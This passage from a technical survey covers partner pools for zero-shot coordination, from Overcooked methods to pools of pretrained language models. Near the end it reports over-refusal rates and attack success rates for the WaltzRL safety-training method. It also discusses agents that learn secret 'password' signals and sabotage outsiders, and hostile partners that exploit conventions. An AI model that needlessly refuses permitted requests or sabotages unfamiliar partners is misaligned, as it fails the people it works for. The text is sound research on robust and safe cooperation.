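Rahman, Cui and Stone, in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, therefore define variety by the responses that partners call for. A set C of learner policies is a coverage set if it contains a best response to every possible partner ρ:

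for every ρ, some π in C has J(π, ρ) = max over π′ of J(π′, ρ)

A minimum coverage set is a coverage set that would stop being one if you removed any of its policies. For the four partners in the table, the set contains "serves" and "fetches onions". Doing both jobs is never the best response, so the set excludes it. A good pool needs at least one partner for each policy in the set.

Coverage also depends on what the reward measures. If the reward doesn't account for harm, the same response may be best for a partner that asks for something harmful and one that asks for something harmless. The learner could then train with a pool that covers every best response and never learn to refuse.

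In a small game, a trainer can find the minimum coverage set by listing all deterministic policies and keeping only those that are the best response to at least one partner. In most games the list is far too long, so Rahman and colleagues search for K policies at once. The trainer must choose K without knowing how many policies the minimum coverage set contains.

### Rewarding partners for failing with each other

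Another approach is to look for partners that do badly with each other's teammates. In a simple version, the trainer builds the pool one partner at a time. Each new partner ρₖ learns together with its own teammate πₖ, and the pair maximises:

J(πₖ, ρₖ) − λ × (the highest score ρₖ gets with the teammate of any earlier partner)

This works well for the cooks in the table. Suppose the pool already has the clockwise onion partner, whose teammate serves, and the serving partner, whose teammate fetches onions. If λ is 1, adding the anticlockwise onion partner gains nothing, because it scores 10 with both its own teammate and the clockwise partner's.

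However, this objective can miss partners that a learner needs. Suppose a partner switches between the two jobs. It scores 7 with a teammate that switches in step with it, and 6 with a teammate that sticks to one job. Another partner is simply clumsy and scores 3 with its own teammate and 0 with the others. The three candidates are then worth:

- anticlockwise onion partner: 10 − 10λ
- switching partner: 7 − 6λ
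- clumsy partner: 3

Only the switching partner teaches the learner something new and useful, but no value of λ ranks it first. It outranks the onion partner only if λ is above 0.75, and the clumsy partner only if λ is below about 0.67. Rahman and colleagues find the same kind of failure in simple cooperative games, when an agent following one convention also scores highly with the best response to another.

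Their own method, L-BRDiv, replaces the penalty with constraints. It maximises the sum of the scores J(πₖ, ρₖ), subject to two conditions for every other pair j, where τ is a small positive number:

- J(πⱼ, ρₖ) + τ ≤ J(πₖ, ρₖ), so partner k does best with its own teammate
- J(πₖ, ρⱼ) + τ ≤ J(πₖ, ρₖ), so teammate k does best with its own partner

The anticlockwise onion partner breaks the first condition. The switching partner meets it because 7 is more than 6. It also meets the second if its teammate scores below 7 with the other partners, and is then a better choice than the clumsy partner because it adds 7 to the sum instead of 3. In training, each constraint has its own weight, which rises while the constraint is broken and falls once it holds, so the trainer doesn't have to tune λ. Rahman and colleagues report that this produced more robust agents than earlier methods in a broader range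 of two-player games.

### Sabotage

A partner can score badly with outsiders because it follows a different convention or because it detects them and deliberately spoils the game. For example, two cooks might learn to touch a particular counter in the first second. If both do so, they cook normally. Otherwise, they block the passage. The pair loses only one second and scores almost the maximum together, but each cook scores nothing with anyone else. Penalizing high cross-play scores rewards this sabotage as much as a real difference in convention.

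A partner like this is nearly useless for training. Rahman and colleagues point out that a learner can score well with it only if the learner happens to try the same actions as the partner's intended teammate. Even a learner that finds the password learns nothing about honest partners, who don't use one.

CoMeDi is a method designed to prevent sabotage. In CoMeDi one policy plays both seats, and, as Teiletche and colleagues set it out, each new partner maximises three terms:

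J(ρ, ρ) − λ₁ J(ρ, ρ\*) + λ₂ M(ρ, ρ\*)

Here ρ\* is the existing partner that ρ works best with. The first two terms reward a new convention, as before. The third, M, is the score from "mixed play", in which ρ and ρ\* start a game together and ρ takes over both seats at a random moment. Only the reward after that moment counts. The original implementation sets λ₁ to 0.25 and λ₂ to 1.

Mixed play penalizes sabotage. A saboteur starts the episode with an outsider, doesn't receive the signal its copies use to recognize each other, and blocks the passage. When a copy then replaces the outsider, neither has given the signal, so the two keep blocking each other and score nothing. A partner that merely walks anticlockwise loses little, because it can resume its usual routine with its copy right after the switch.

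CoMeDi's repair can also exclude honest partners. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built an Overcooked kitchen where cooks can make either onion or tomato soup. If one cook tries to make onion soup and the other tomato, they can ruin the dish irreversibly. Even a good pair scores badly after such a start, so CoMeDi did not put both kinds of cook in its pool, and agents trained with the pool never learned to use tomatoes. CoMeDi thus tends to leave out clashes that do lasting damage, which are the ones a learner most needs to practise avoiding.

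Rahman and colleagues did not try to solve the problem of sabotage. In one of their test games, they removed information about the teammate, presumably so that a partner could not tell who it was playing with.

### A model that generates partners

A pool of eight partners gives the learner only eight examples of how a partner might play. Liang and colleagues use a pool to train a generator of new partners, in a method called GAMMA:

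1. Pair the agents in an existing pool and record 100,000 games.
2. Train an encoder network that compresses each recorded game into 16 numbers describing how one of the players behaves.
3. Train a decoder network that predicts the player's next action from those numbers and the game so far.
4. For each training episode, draw 16 new numbers at random and let the decoder play as the partner.

New numbers often fall between those of two recorded players, so the decoder can produce styles that no agent in the pool had. Liang and colleagues then tested agents with 80 people in one-minute games. The table compares agents trained directly with a pool to agents trained with partners that GAMMA generated from that pool. The last row starts from a few dozen recorded human games instead of a simulated pool, and "direct" there means training with a model that imitates people.

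| Source of partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, GAMMA | Onion or tomato, direct | Onion or tomato, GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| Maximum entropy | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Human games | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |

GAMMA raised the score in seven of the eight comparisons, and six of the gains were statistically significant. But the generator depends on its data, a limitation Liang and colleagues describe as "garbage in, garbage out." When trained on CoMeDi's pool, it couldn't produce partners that cook tomatoes.

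In the kitchen with two soups, the agent trained with a simple imitation of people beat every agent trained directly with a simulated pool. So a few dozen real games covered what people do there better than any of the simulated pools did. The training method that produced the best agent in both kitchens combined simulated and human play by drawing the 16 numbers from around the average for recorded human games. That agent scored 91.1 in Counter Circuit and 93.1 with two soups, although its lead over the imitation-trained agent with two soups was not significant (p = 0.43).

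### Partners written as programs

PopGen, the method of Teiletche and colleagues, measures variety in words. A language model writes many descriptions of how someone might play, such as "onion-to-pot master", and then picks the best ones. Another network turns each description into a list of numbers eₖ of length 1, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists. The variety of the pool is the average distance between these lists:

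D = 2 / (K(K − 1)) × Σ over pairs k < l of √( 2(1 − eₖ · eₗ) )

The language model then writes a Python program for each description. A second model checks the program's play against the description and helps produce feedback for the next attempt.

Teiletche and colleagues trained learners with each kind of pool in four games. They tested each learner with four hand-written partners per game that it had never met, and recorded its score with the partner it did worst with:

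| Training pool | Landmarks | Foraging | Hunting | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopGen | 1.41 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 31.2 |
| Self-play agents | 0.00 | 0.71 | 1.04 | 0.0 |
| Fictitious co-play | 0.00 | 0.73 | 1.07 | 0.0 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 2.3 |
| CoMeDi | 1.40 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 11.2 |

The zeros in Overcooked have the same cause as the zero in the table of cooks. The self-play partners mostly fetched onions and put them in the pot, so the learner almost never had to, and it scored zero with two test partners that only plate and serve. Fictitious co-play has the same problem because its checkpoints do the same job with less skill.

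These baselines were weak, though. Serving made up 0% of the self-play agents' actions when they played with their own copies, so they had not learned the whole task. They also came from only four seeds, while Strouse and colleagues used 32. PopGen's own worst-partner score in Overcooked varied widely, with a standard deviation of 44.6 over five runs. CoMeDi scored 141 and 112 with the two serving partners, while PopGen scored 53 with each. All the test partners were programs, so it is unclear how well PopGen's learners would do with people.

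The researchers also varied the number of distinct partners in the Overcooked pool, keeping its total size at eight by adding copies. With one or two distinct partners, every learner failed completely with at least one test partner. With three or more, the worst-partner score rose to as much as 39 on average. The variety score stopped growing after four. A single kitchen has few jobs to divide, so a few well-chosen partners can cover them, but an open-ended task for language models would have many more jobs.

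Varied descriptions don't guarantee varied behaviour. On average, the programs matched their descriptions in 66% of test games. When the language model instead wrote a reward function and a new agent learned from it, the agent matched its description in only 43%, and learners trained with those partners did worse in all four games.

### Doing without a pool

Training a whole pool is slow. Yan and colleagues report that maximum entropy training can take over 15 hours for one Overcooked kitchen on a single 3090 Ti graphics card, whereas self-play takes less than an hour. Researchers also have to repeat the process for each kitchen.

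Their own method, E3T, uses one partner that is part copy and part noise:

ρ = ε × (random policy) + (1 − ε) × (copy of the learner)

Yan and colleagues train the learner with a partner that acts like a copy of the learner but, with probability ε, picks an action at random. The copy keeps the partner skilled while the random actions add variety. If ε is 0.3 and there are six possible actions, the partner takes the action its copy would take 75% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. The learner also trains a network to predict the partner's next action from its recent ones. Yan and colleagues report scores that match or beat those of the population methods, with much less computation.

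The E3T paper also proves that when the best response to the noisy partner plays with the original, noise-free one, it scores at most 4αε/(1 − γ)² below the self-play score. Here α is the largest reward per step and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. This guarantee is very loose. At a typical γ of 0.99, no pair can score more than 100α, and the allowed loss is already that large when ε is 0.0025. The case for E3T therefore rests on its test results.

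E3T would also be hard to apply to language models because it trains with partners that sometimes act at random. A random move in a kitchen game looks like an ordinary mistake, but a language model that picks random words produces gibberish, and practising with gibberish is unlikely to prepare a model for a fluent partner with different habits.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, produce more purposeful variety. They take states that came up during training and penalise the partner for entering them:

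r̃ = r − α × (1 if the next state is blocked, otherwise 0)

Here α is the size of the penalty. The partner still has to do the task, so it learns a sensible detour around the blocked states. The trainer changes these states regularly, and each choice leads to a different detour. Blocking an essential state, such as the one where a cook picks up a plate, would only make the partner useless, so as training goes on, the trainer becomes less likely to block states the partner needs to perform well. The learner trains half the time with copies of itself and half with these partners. It receives the ordinary reward and, unlike the partner, doesn't know which states are blocked.

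Kang and colleagues tested this in a game where four agents must each reach a different one of four squares, which they can divide up in 24 ways. The table gives each method's scores.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 990.0 | 77.4 |
| Fictitious co-play | 987.0 | 236.3 |
| Maximum entropy | 960.0 | 127.6 |
| GAMMA | 942.5 | 146.1 |
| E3T | 990.0 | 130.8 |
| State blocking | 982.0 | 957.2 |

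State blocking took 30 million training steps, the same as most of the other methods and fewer than GAMMA's 100 million. It also uses E3T's random actions and partner-prediction network, but E3T alone scored only 130.8, so the blocking seems to account for most of the gain. Kang and colleagues tuned state blocking's settings separately for each game, which may have inflated the result. The cross-play tests pair only agents from different runs of the same method, but they report good results with human partners too.

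### Varying the game instead of the partner

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, train an agent only with a copy of itself and change the game in every episode. In their simplest test, a red and a blue agent earn points by moving to different green squares. If the squares never move, self-play agents learn a rule such as "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails with a partner that learned the opposite. If the squares and starting positions change every episode, no fixed rule works, so each agent has to watch where the other is going. Agents trained this way scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on a layout they had never seen, where a perfect partner would score 0.955.

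The researchers then built a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ Overcooked kitchens. They trained agents with each method for 3 billion steps and tested them in 100 new kitchens. Agents trained in a single kitchen with fictitious co-play or E3T scored 0 in all of them. The agents trained across kitchens also did better in cross-play in the five standard kitchens, even though only the single-kitchen agents had trained there. Training the cross-kitchen agents for another 100 million steps in one kitchen raised their cross-play score in that kitchen but lowered their score in new ones.

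The result was less clear with 80 human players. E3T earned more points in the kitchens it had trained in, but people rated the agents trained across kitchens as more adaptable and less frustrating. Those agents also collided with people less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that moving out of the way may be a general norm that helps with most partners, even if it sometimes lowers the score.

Jha and colleagues also tried to combine varied partners with varied games, but, according to Zhang and colleagues, standard models did not perform well on the combination. Cross Environment Co-Play combines them and adds the task of predicting the game's next state. This task seems to matter, because removing it clearly lowered cross-play scores. The learner also adapted to its partner's skill. In one situation, it put its onion in the nearest pot if the partner was well trained, and otherwise went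 to a pot that needed one more onion to start cooking.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the partners in each pool disagreed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their actions in the same situations. Their own pool averaged 0.299 over the five standard kitchens, compared with 0.309 for fictitious co-play, 0.336 for maximum entropy training and 0.429 for CoMeDi. Yet the learner trained with their pool, the least varied, did significantly better with people than the other three learners. That learner also trained in many kitchens and had the prediction task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pool, but it gives little support for judging a pool by how differently its members act. An average also doesn't show whether some partners are near-duplicates. In one kitchen, two of the eight maximum entropy partners were almost identical, with a divergence of only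 0.005.

Combining both kinds of variety takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues trained each agent for 3 billion steps, so six partners and one learner need 21 billion. That is feasible when one graphics card simulates about 30,000 steps a second. With language models, a single step can be a whole message, so a trainer would need to use already trained partners.

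## Building a partner pool from pretrained language models

Few developers could train dozens of language models from scratch to serve as partners, but they can choose from many existing ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) mentions a public leaderboard with over 2,000. A trainer could freeze some of these models and train a new agent with them. The partners in fictitious co-play differed in random seed, stage of training and, in one experiment, network architecture. Pretrained models offer rough counterparts to all three. A trainer can also change a language model's behaviour by writing it a role, which is not possible with game agents.

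### Seeds and sampling temperature

The cheapest stand-in for a new training seed is to sample from the same language model again, perhaps at a different temperature. Temperature T changes the probability p(w) of each possible next token w:

p_T(w) = p(w)^(1/T) / Σᵥ p(v)^(1/T)

Suppose a model playing Bob in Cat & Dog reads the light as "cat" with probability 0.9 and as "dog" with probability 0.1. At temperature T = 2, these probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. The model is now less predictable, but no temperature makes it favour "dog", whereas a new seed could.

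*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) finds that resampling the same model adds little. Small models made Fermi estimates, rough guesses at quantities that are hard to look up. In four comparisons, the errors of two draws from the same model had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.91, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for draws from different models. Almost no correlation remained between a model's draws once its average error on each question was subtracted. Resampling therefore varies the noise around a model's usual answer without changing that answer.

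Fine-tuning several copies of one model with different seeds comes closer to what Strouse and colleagues did. It takes far less compute than pretraining, but every copy starts with the same knowledge and habits.

### Architectures and model families

A model from another company differs in architecture, in much of its training data and in its safety training, so changing families looks like the richest source of variety. Kim and colleagues tested how different such models are by looking at their mistakes. For each pair of models i and j, they computed:

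A(i, j) = (questions both get wrong with the same answer) / (questions both get wrong)

Counting only mistakes matters because two accurate models agree on most questions by both being right. The data came from two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, HELM and one run by Hugging Face.

| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 71 | 349 |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 0.600 | 0.423 |
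| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 0.333 | 0.127 |
| Extra agreement if both come from one company | 0.022 | 0.066 |
| Extra agreement if both are one standard deviation more accurate | 0.135 | 0.050 |

On HELM, accuracy increases the similarity between two models far more than a shared developer does. A pool made of the best model from each company may therefore be less varied than the company names suggest. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer matters slightly more than accuracy, and a shared architecture increases similarity by another 0.076.

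Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because exam questions often contain one tempting wrong answer that would mislead unrelated people too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 0.843, below the best single model's 0.905, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

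Partners mostly write open-ended text, so similarity in that kind of text may matter more. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected answers to 100 open-ended requests from 25 models and compared the answers' embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

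Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these numbers look worse than they are. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at answers to the same request that express different ideas. Their median similarity is 0.70 to 0.72, about the lower end of the range between models. Some excess similarity remains, because pairs of answers to the same request exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas do. Nobody has collected comparable answers from people, so it is unclear whether people would vary more.

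Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models from three companies for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. If habits of cooperation were equally concentrated, about eight partners in a pool of ten would have the same habit.

### Why ten models can count as two

A standard formula converts correlation into an effective number of models. If N models make errors with variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, their average error has this variance:

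σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

The average of N_eff independent models would have variance σ²/N_eff. Setting the two equal gives the version that *The Universe of Universes* (2026) applies to groups of language models:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

At the highest correlations from the Fermi estimates, ten draws from one model are equivalent to about 1.1 independent models, and ten different models to about 1.6. Each added model helps less, because N_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand models are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

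Other measurements also suggest that a group of models can provide far fewer independent judgments than its size implies. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models provided about 1.6 independent evaluations. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images, from eight families, and found a correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. Using the whole table of correlations instead of the average, it estimates that the 17 models are equivalent to 2.86 independent voters. But the Fermi study could not distinguish same-family pairs from other pairs, so a family label is an imperfect guide to similarity.

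The formula gives the number of independent votes, but training depends on how many different best responses the partners require from a learner. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 interpret the light in Cat & Dog in opposite ways, yet they could still make identical mistakes on an exam. It is also possible for two models with unrelated exam errors to require the same response. A trainer can find out how many best responses a set of partners requires only by pairing models on the task itself.

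Correlated errors still suggest that the models in a pool share blind spots. If all ten models treat "the team is fine with this" as permission to delete a file, the learner never practises with a partner that checks who on the team gave permission.

### Checkpoints, sizes and skill

Half-trained checkpoints helped a lot in Overcooked, but they have no exact equivalent here, since an early checkpoint of a language model produces near-gibberish. The usable stages come late in training and include the base model, which has only learned to continue text, the version trained to follow instructions, and older releases. These differ in skill and in how much safety training they have had. Earlier work that Kim and colleagues cite found less variety in the output of models fine-tuned on human feedback, so earlier stages may keep some variety that later ones lose. However, successive stages of one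 model share their pretraining and probably many of the behaviors it produced.

Smaller models are another source of weak partners. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested how well 32 models collaborate, using mazes on a 6 × 6 grid. Each model solved mazes in three settings:

- alone, with the full map
- alone, with the map split into two copies that each hide about half the cells
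- with a copy of itself, where each has one of the incomplete maps and both must agree on every move.

The score was (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the best path and b is the distance from the last valid position to the goal. It is 1 for a solved maze, 0 for no progress, and negative if the agents end up farther from the goal than they started. About half the models were close to perfect alone with the full map, but almost all of them did worse when paired with a copy of themselves.

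Distilled models, which learn by imitating a larger model, had especially large drops, such as the one from GPT-5 to GPT-5-nano. But size alone didn't decide the result, since Grok 3 Mini, which is reportedly not distilled, did better with its copy than the larger Grok 3. A trainer who picks weak and strong partners by their solo leaderboard scores could therefore rank them incorrectly.

### Roles written as prompts

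The easiest way to vary partners is to give them written roles. A role can make a partner terse, hurried, or inclined to leave most of the work to others, a problem Qu and colleagues also note in large AI models. But a role changes what a model tries to do, not what it knows, and its effect may be superficial. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the 15 models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of how many directions the answers varied in nearly tripled, from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be due to chance.

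Srikanth, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Prompt Generation for Diverse Human-like Teaming and Communication*, select roles by what the agents do instead of how they sound. Their method, PLAN-QD, works in a cooking game with two players:

1. Choose the behaviours that should vary, such as how many more onions one cook chops than the other.
2. Divide the possible values into cells, and keep the best pair of roles found so far for each cell.
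3. Pick a pair of roles from a filled cell and ask a language model to rewrite it so that a chosen behaviour increases or decreases.
4. Let two agents play with the new roles four times, and take the median score and behaviour.
5. Store the new pair if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the pair already there.

The researchers compared this with asking a model for 100 variations of the starting roles without a target. Each method could test 100 pairs. The table gives the share of cells each method filled, averaged over pairs of the behaviours that PLAN-QD was set to vary.

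| Kitchen | Messages allowed | PLAN-QD | Untargeted rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | No | 35.3% | 29.8% |
| Open | Yes | 34.2% | 24.8% |
| Forced coordination | No | 13.2% | 5.8% |
| Forced coordination | Yes | 8.8% | 5.2% |

PLAN-QD also filled more cells for behaviours it had not targeted. In a study with 54 people, adding communication changed teamwork in the same direction for people and the generated agents in 12 of 16 comparisons.

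The experiments show that the teams differ, but not that a learner trained with them cooperates better with unfamiliar partners. The method finds only the kinds of difference that the trainer thought to measure. In safety training, the pool may also lack partners that ask for something harmful, because a safety-trained model may refuse to play that role.

### Mixed teams in Hanabi and in mazes

In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, mixed Hanabi teams had scores between those of teams using only the stronger model and teams using only the weaker one. Even a five-player team with just one Grok 3 Mini player and four o4-mini players scored about 1.7 points higher than a team of five o4-mini players.

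Hanabi depends less on shared conventions than signalling games do, so this need not contradict the failures in those games. Off-belief agents scored nearly 21 points in two-player Hanabi using only the literal content of hints, while the language models averaged 11 to 15. The models lost many of their points by losing track of the game. o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 3.7 points lower when they had to keep their own notes instead of receiving deductions from the game software. A stronger player keeps better track of the game without sharing a private code with its teammates. The light in Cat & Dog has no literal meaning, so the two players must share a code or guess.

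The scoring also matters, because the Hanabi teams kept the points they had earned when they ran out of lives, whereas one wrong guess in Cat & Dog costs 10 points. If language models improve at Hanabi, they will probably rely more on inferring why a partner chose a hint, and mixed teams could then score below both models. Testing two different models that each score over 20 in self-play would show whether this happens.

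Models from different families also played Hanabi differently when given the same information. Gemini 2.5 Pro took risks until it had lost two lives and then played carefully, while Grok 3 Mini avoided losing lives throughout. Different families can therefore supply partners with different playing styles, even if they make similar errors on exams.

The mazes show how conventions cause trouble in free text. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one gave positions as (row, column) and the other read them as (column, row). The start (1,1) and goal (5,5) are the same in both systems, so the mismatch wasn't apparent at first. Unlike Alice in Cat & Dog, these agents could have said which system they meant. In its opening message, o3 set out a complete coordinate system, asked for the missing information and proposed next steps. GPT-4.1-mini explained only what the map symbols meant.

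A useful pool should therefore include partners that leave their conventions unstated, so that the learner practices asking about them. Davidson and colleagues also found that results in mixed pairs depended heavily on which model spoke first. Having a strong model write the first few messages before a weaker one took over closed much of the gap. A learner that always speaks first in training would get no practice responding to a partner's opening message.

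Partners also differ in how far their stated confidence can be trusted. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, tested agents that exchange probabilities for each possible move instead of naming only their preferred one. Probabilities carry more information, but those that pretrained models wrote out were often no more useful than the bare move. For a yes-or-no decision, Shi and colleagues describe a distorted report p̂ with two numbers:

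p̂ = ½ + c(p − ½) + λ(q − ½)

Here p is the probability that the evidence supports, and q is the probability the other agent just reported. A value of c above 1 means the agent is overconfident, and a positive λ means it leans toward q. With p = 0.6, q = 0.9, c = 1 and λ = 0.5, the agent reports 0.8. Correcting the reports based on how often past ones proved right consistently improved results. A trainer could vary c and λ across the pool by editing the probabilities that partners send, so that the learner doesn't get used to one partner's level of confidence.

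### A safety-trained pair

None of these mixed-team tests measured safety, but *The Alignment Waltz* did, for a method called WaltzRL. Its conversation and feedback models both start as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After the conversation model answers the user, the feedback model labels the answer as unsafe, an over-refusal, or neither. If it finds a problem, it writes advice, and the conversation model revises its answer once.

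The conversation model earns 1 if its answer is neither unsafe nor an over-refusal, and 0 otherwise. The main part of the feedback model's reward is the improvement it causes:

improvement = (reward of the revised answer) − (reward of the first answer)

The feedback model receives a reward of 1 when its advice turns a needless refusal into a helpful answer and −1 when its advice spoils a good answer. These rewards apply only if it also labelled the first answer correctly. The feedback model trains first while the conversation model stays frozen, and then both train together. The table gives average results on three sets of attacks and two sets of harmless requests that models often refuse.

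| Set-up | Attack success rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation model alone, untrained | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Conversation model alone, trained | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| Both models, untrained | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| Only the feedback model trained | 5.1% | 14.2% |
| Both trained together | 3.7% | 7.6% |

Joint training was best on both measures, but most of the improvement in over-refusal doesn't seem to need a partner, because training the conversation model alone brought the rate down to 8.6%. The partner helped mainly against attacks, where the rate fell from 12.2% to 3.7%.

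Training only the feedback model most closely resembles working with another company's model. It achieved about 94% of joint training's reduction in attack success and about 64% of its reduction in over-refusal. Frozen partners therefore look workable for safety training, though with somewhat less helpfulness than joint training.

However, the paper tests the feedback model only with the conversation model it trained with. The feedback model sometimes wrote out the ideal answer, which works if its partner copies the text, but a model from another family might ignore it or quote it back to the user. A simple test would pair feedback models with conversation models from other training runs and families. If a feedback model does worse with these partners, the natural fix would be to train it with a pool of frozen conversation models.

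### What counts as held out

In Overcooked, a partner is held out if it comes from a new seed and is not in the pool. Language models can share ancestry, so the pool may contain a near-copy of a model that was left out of it. Kim and colleagues found that the Llama 3.2 vision model and Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer on 97% of the HELM questions that both got wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87% of their shared errors. A trainer who put one model from either pair in the pool and tested with the other would learn almost nothing about coordination with unfamiliar partners.

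A workable definition needs both a rule about origins and a measurement. A partner h is held out from a pool if it meets these conditions:

- It shares no ancestor weights with the learner or any pool member, and none of them learned from another's outputs, as far as their developers disclose.
- For every pool member ρ, A(h, ρ) is no higher than is usual for models of similar accuracy from different families.
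- The trainer did not use h to write roles, choose settings or judge results.

Similar accuracy matters in the second condition because accurate models agree more even when unrelated. The third condition covers a less obvious leak, since a judge from the held-out family could make the learner look better or worse with that family than it is. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, particularly those from its own company, because it accepts mistakes it would also make.

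Shared web text is harder to rule out. *The Universe of Universes* proposes an index from 0 to 1 for the overlap between two models' training data, but computing it requires records of the data's sources. Jiang and colleagues could not explain the similarity between model families because companies keep their training details private. A "held-out" partner can therefore come from a separate family, but it cannot be assumed to be independent.

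### A concrete pool

A first pool could use four families, with a large model, a small model and an older release from each. Twelve models with three roles each make 36 partners. Two more families stay out of the pool, one for choosing settings and the other for a single final test. The trainer would then proceed as follows:

1. Measure A(i, j) for all 66 pairs of pool models and replace any near-duplicates.
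2. Search for roles as PLAN-QD does, but vary behaviours that matter for safety, such as how clearly a partner states who authorised a task and how much checking it leaves to the learner.
3. Write tasks in pairs that look alike, one legitimate and one harmful, so that neither always helping nor always refusing earns a high reward.
4. Run short trials and drop any partner that calls for the same responses as another.
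5. For each conversation, draw a family at random, then a model, then a role, and let the partner speak first half the time.
6. Reward the learner for finishing legitimate tasks and for declining the harmful part of the others.

Drawing the model family first prevents a company with many releases from dominating the pool. Developers could also add new roles during training as the learner improves. Teiletche and colleagues suggest this for their own method so that it can target the learner's current weaknesses.

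The results should appear separately for new roles on pool models, new models from pool families, and the held-out family. Two comparison runs, each as long as the main run, would show which parts of the pool improve results. One would train the learner only with copies of itself, and the other with a single outside model playing all 36 roles. If the second run does as well with the held-out family as training on the full pool, the extra families add little.

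### The cost of frozen and co-trained partners

Suppose that generating a token costs one unit and training on it costs three, since the backward pass that computes the updates takes roughly twice as much work as the forward pass. Suppose also that both agents are the same size and write equally long messages, and ignore the cost of reading. For every token that each side writes, the costs are:

| Set-up | Learner | Partner | Total |
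|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen partner, same size | 1 + 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Co-trained partner, same size | 1 + 3 | 1 + 3 | 8 |
| Frozen partner, nine times larger | 1 + 3 | 9 | 13 |
| Co-trained partner, nine times larger | 1 + 3 | 9 + 27 | 40 |

Co-training with a partner of equal size takes 1.6 times as much compute as training with a fixed partner, and co-training with a large partner takes about three times as much. Copying fictitious co-play in full would raise the total from 5 units to 101 if each of twelve partners first trained by self-play for as many conversations as the learner needs, because each partner would add 8 units.

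Frozen partners also need less memory than partners in training. A frozen model with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Training it with a common optimiser such as Adam takes about 96 gigabytes, because the trainer also stores a gradient and two running averages for each parameter. Twelve such partners would need about 190 gigabytes frozen and 1,150 in training, though a trainer can load them in turn. Updating only a small set of added weights would narrow the difference.

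Searching for roles takes additional computation. PLAN-QD tests 100 pairs of roles in four games each, or 400 games for one kitchen under one set of communication rules, and Srikanth and colleagues list the computation required as a limitation. But a trainer needs to run the search only once per pool, and can reuse the roles for every learner trained afterwards.

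## Partners that attack: average and worst-case training

Most of the methods covered so far train an agent with partners that earn the same reward as it does. An adversarial partner instead tries to make the agent fail or do harm. A developer can add such partners to the training pool, but then has to decide how much weight to give them.

### Guarantees that need a shared reward

Hu and colleagues' argument for other-play holds only if both developers want their agents to score well together. A hostile developer gains by switching to another learning rule, and can also study the other agent's habits before the two agents meet.

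Cat & Dog shows how an attacking partner can exploit a convention. Suppose Bob takes "light on" to mean cat and "light off" to mean dog, and Alice wants to minimize his score. She turns the light on for dogs and off for cats, and Bob loses 10 points every time. If Bob is trained with off-belief learning, he ignores the light and takes his half point, and Alice can't make him score less.

But an off-belief Alice still expects sensible play from now on, so she gives up 5 points to remove the wall and counts on Bob to name the animal. A hostile Bob names the other animal, and the score is −15. Alice would have scored 1 point by ending the game at once.

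Fictitious co-play trains the learner to do more of the work when its partner is weak, which may be the wrong response to a partner that fails on purpose. Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly (2022), in *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries*, make a similar point about testing, where an agent might have to act differently with an adversary than with a low-skill partner. Their short position paper has no experiments and cites only one earlier study of ad hoc teamwork with adversaries. They argue that researchers need to specify which adversaries may join a team, how often they join, how much they vary, and how the reward accounts for their number and type. The saboteurs that some pool-building methods create by accident don't fill this gap, because a learner can do little with them except guess their password.

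### A trusting policy and a guarded one

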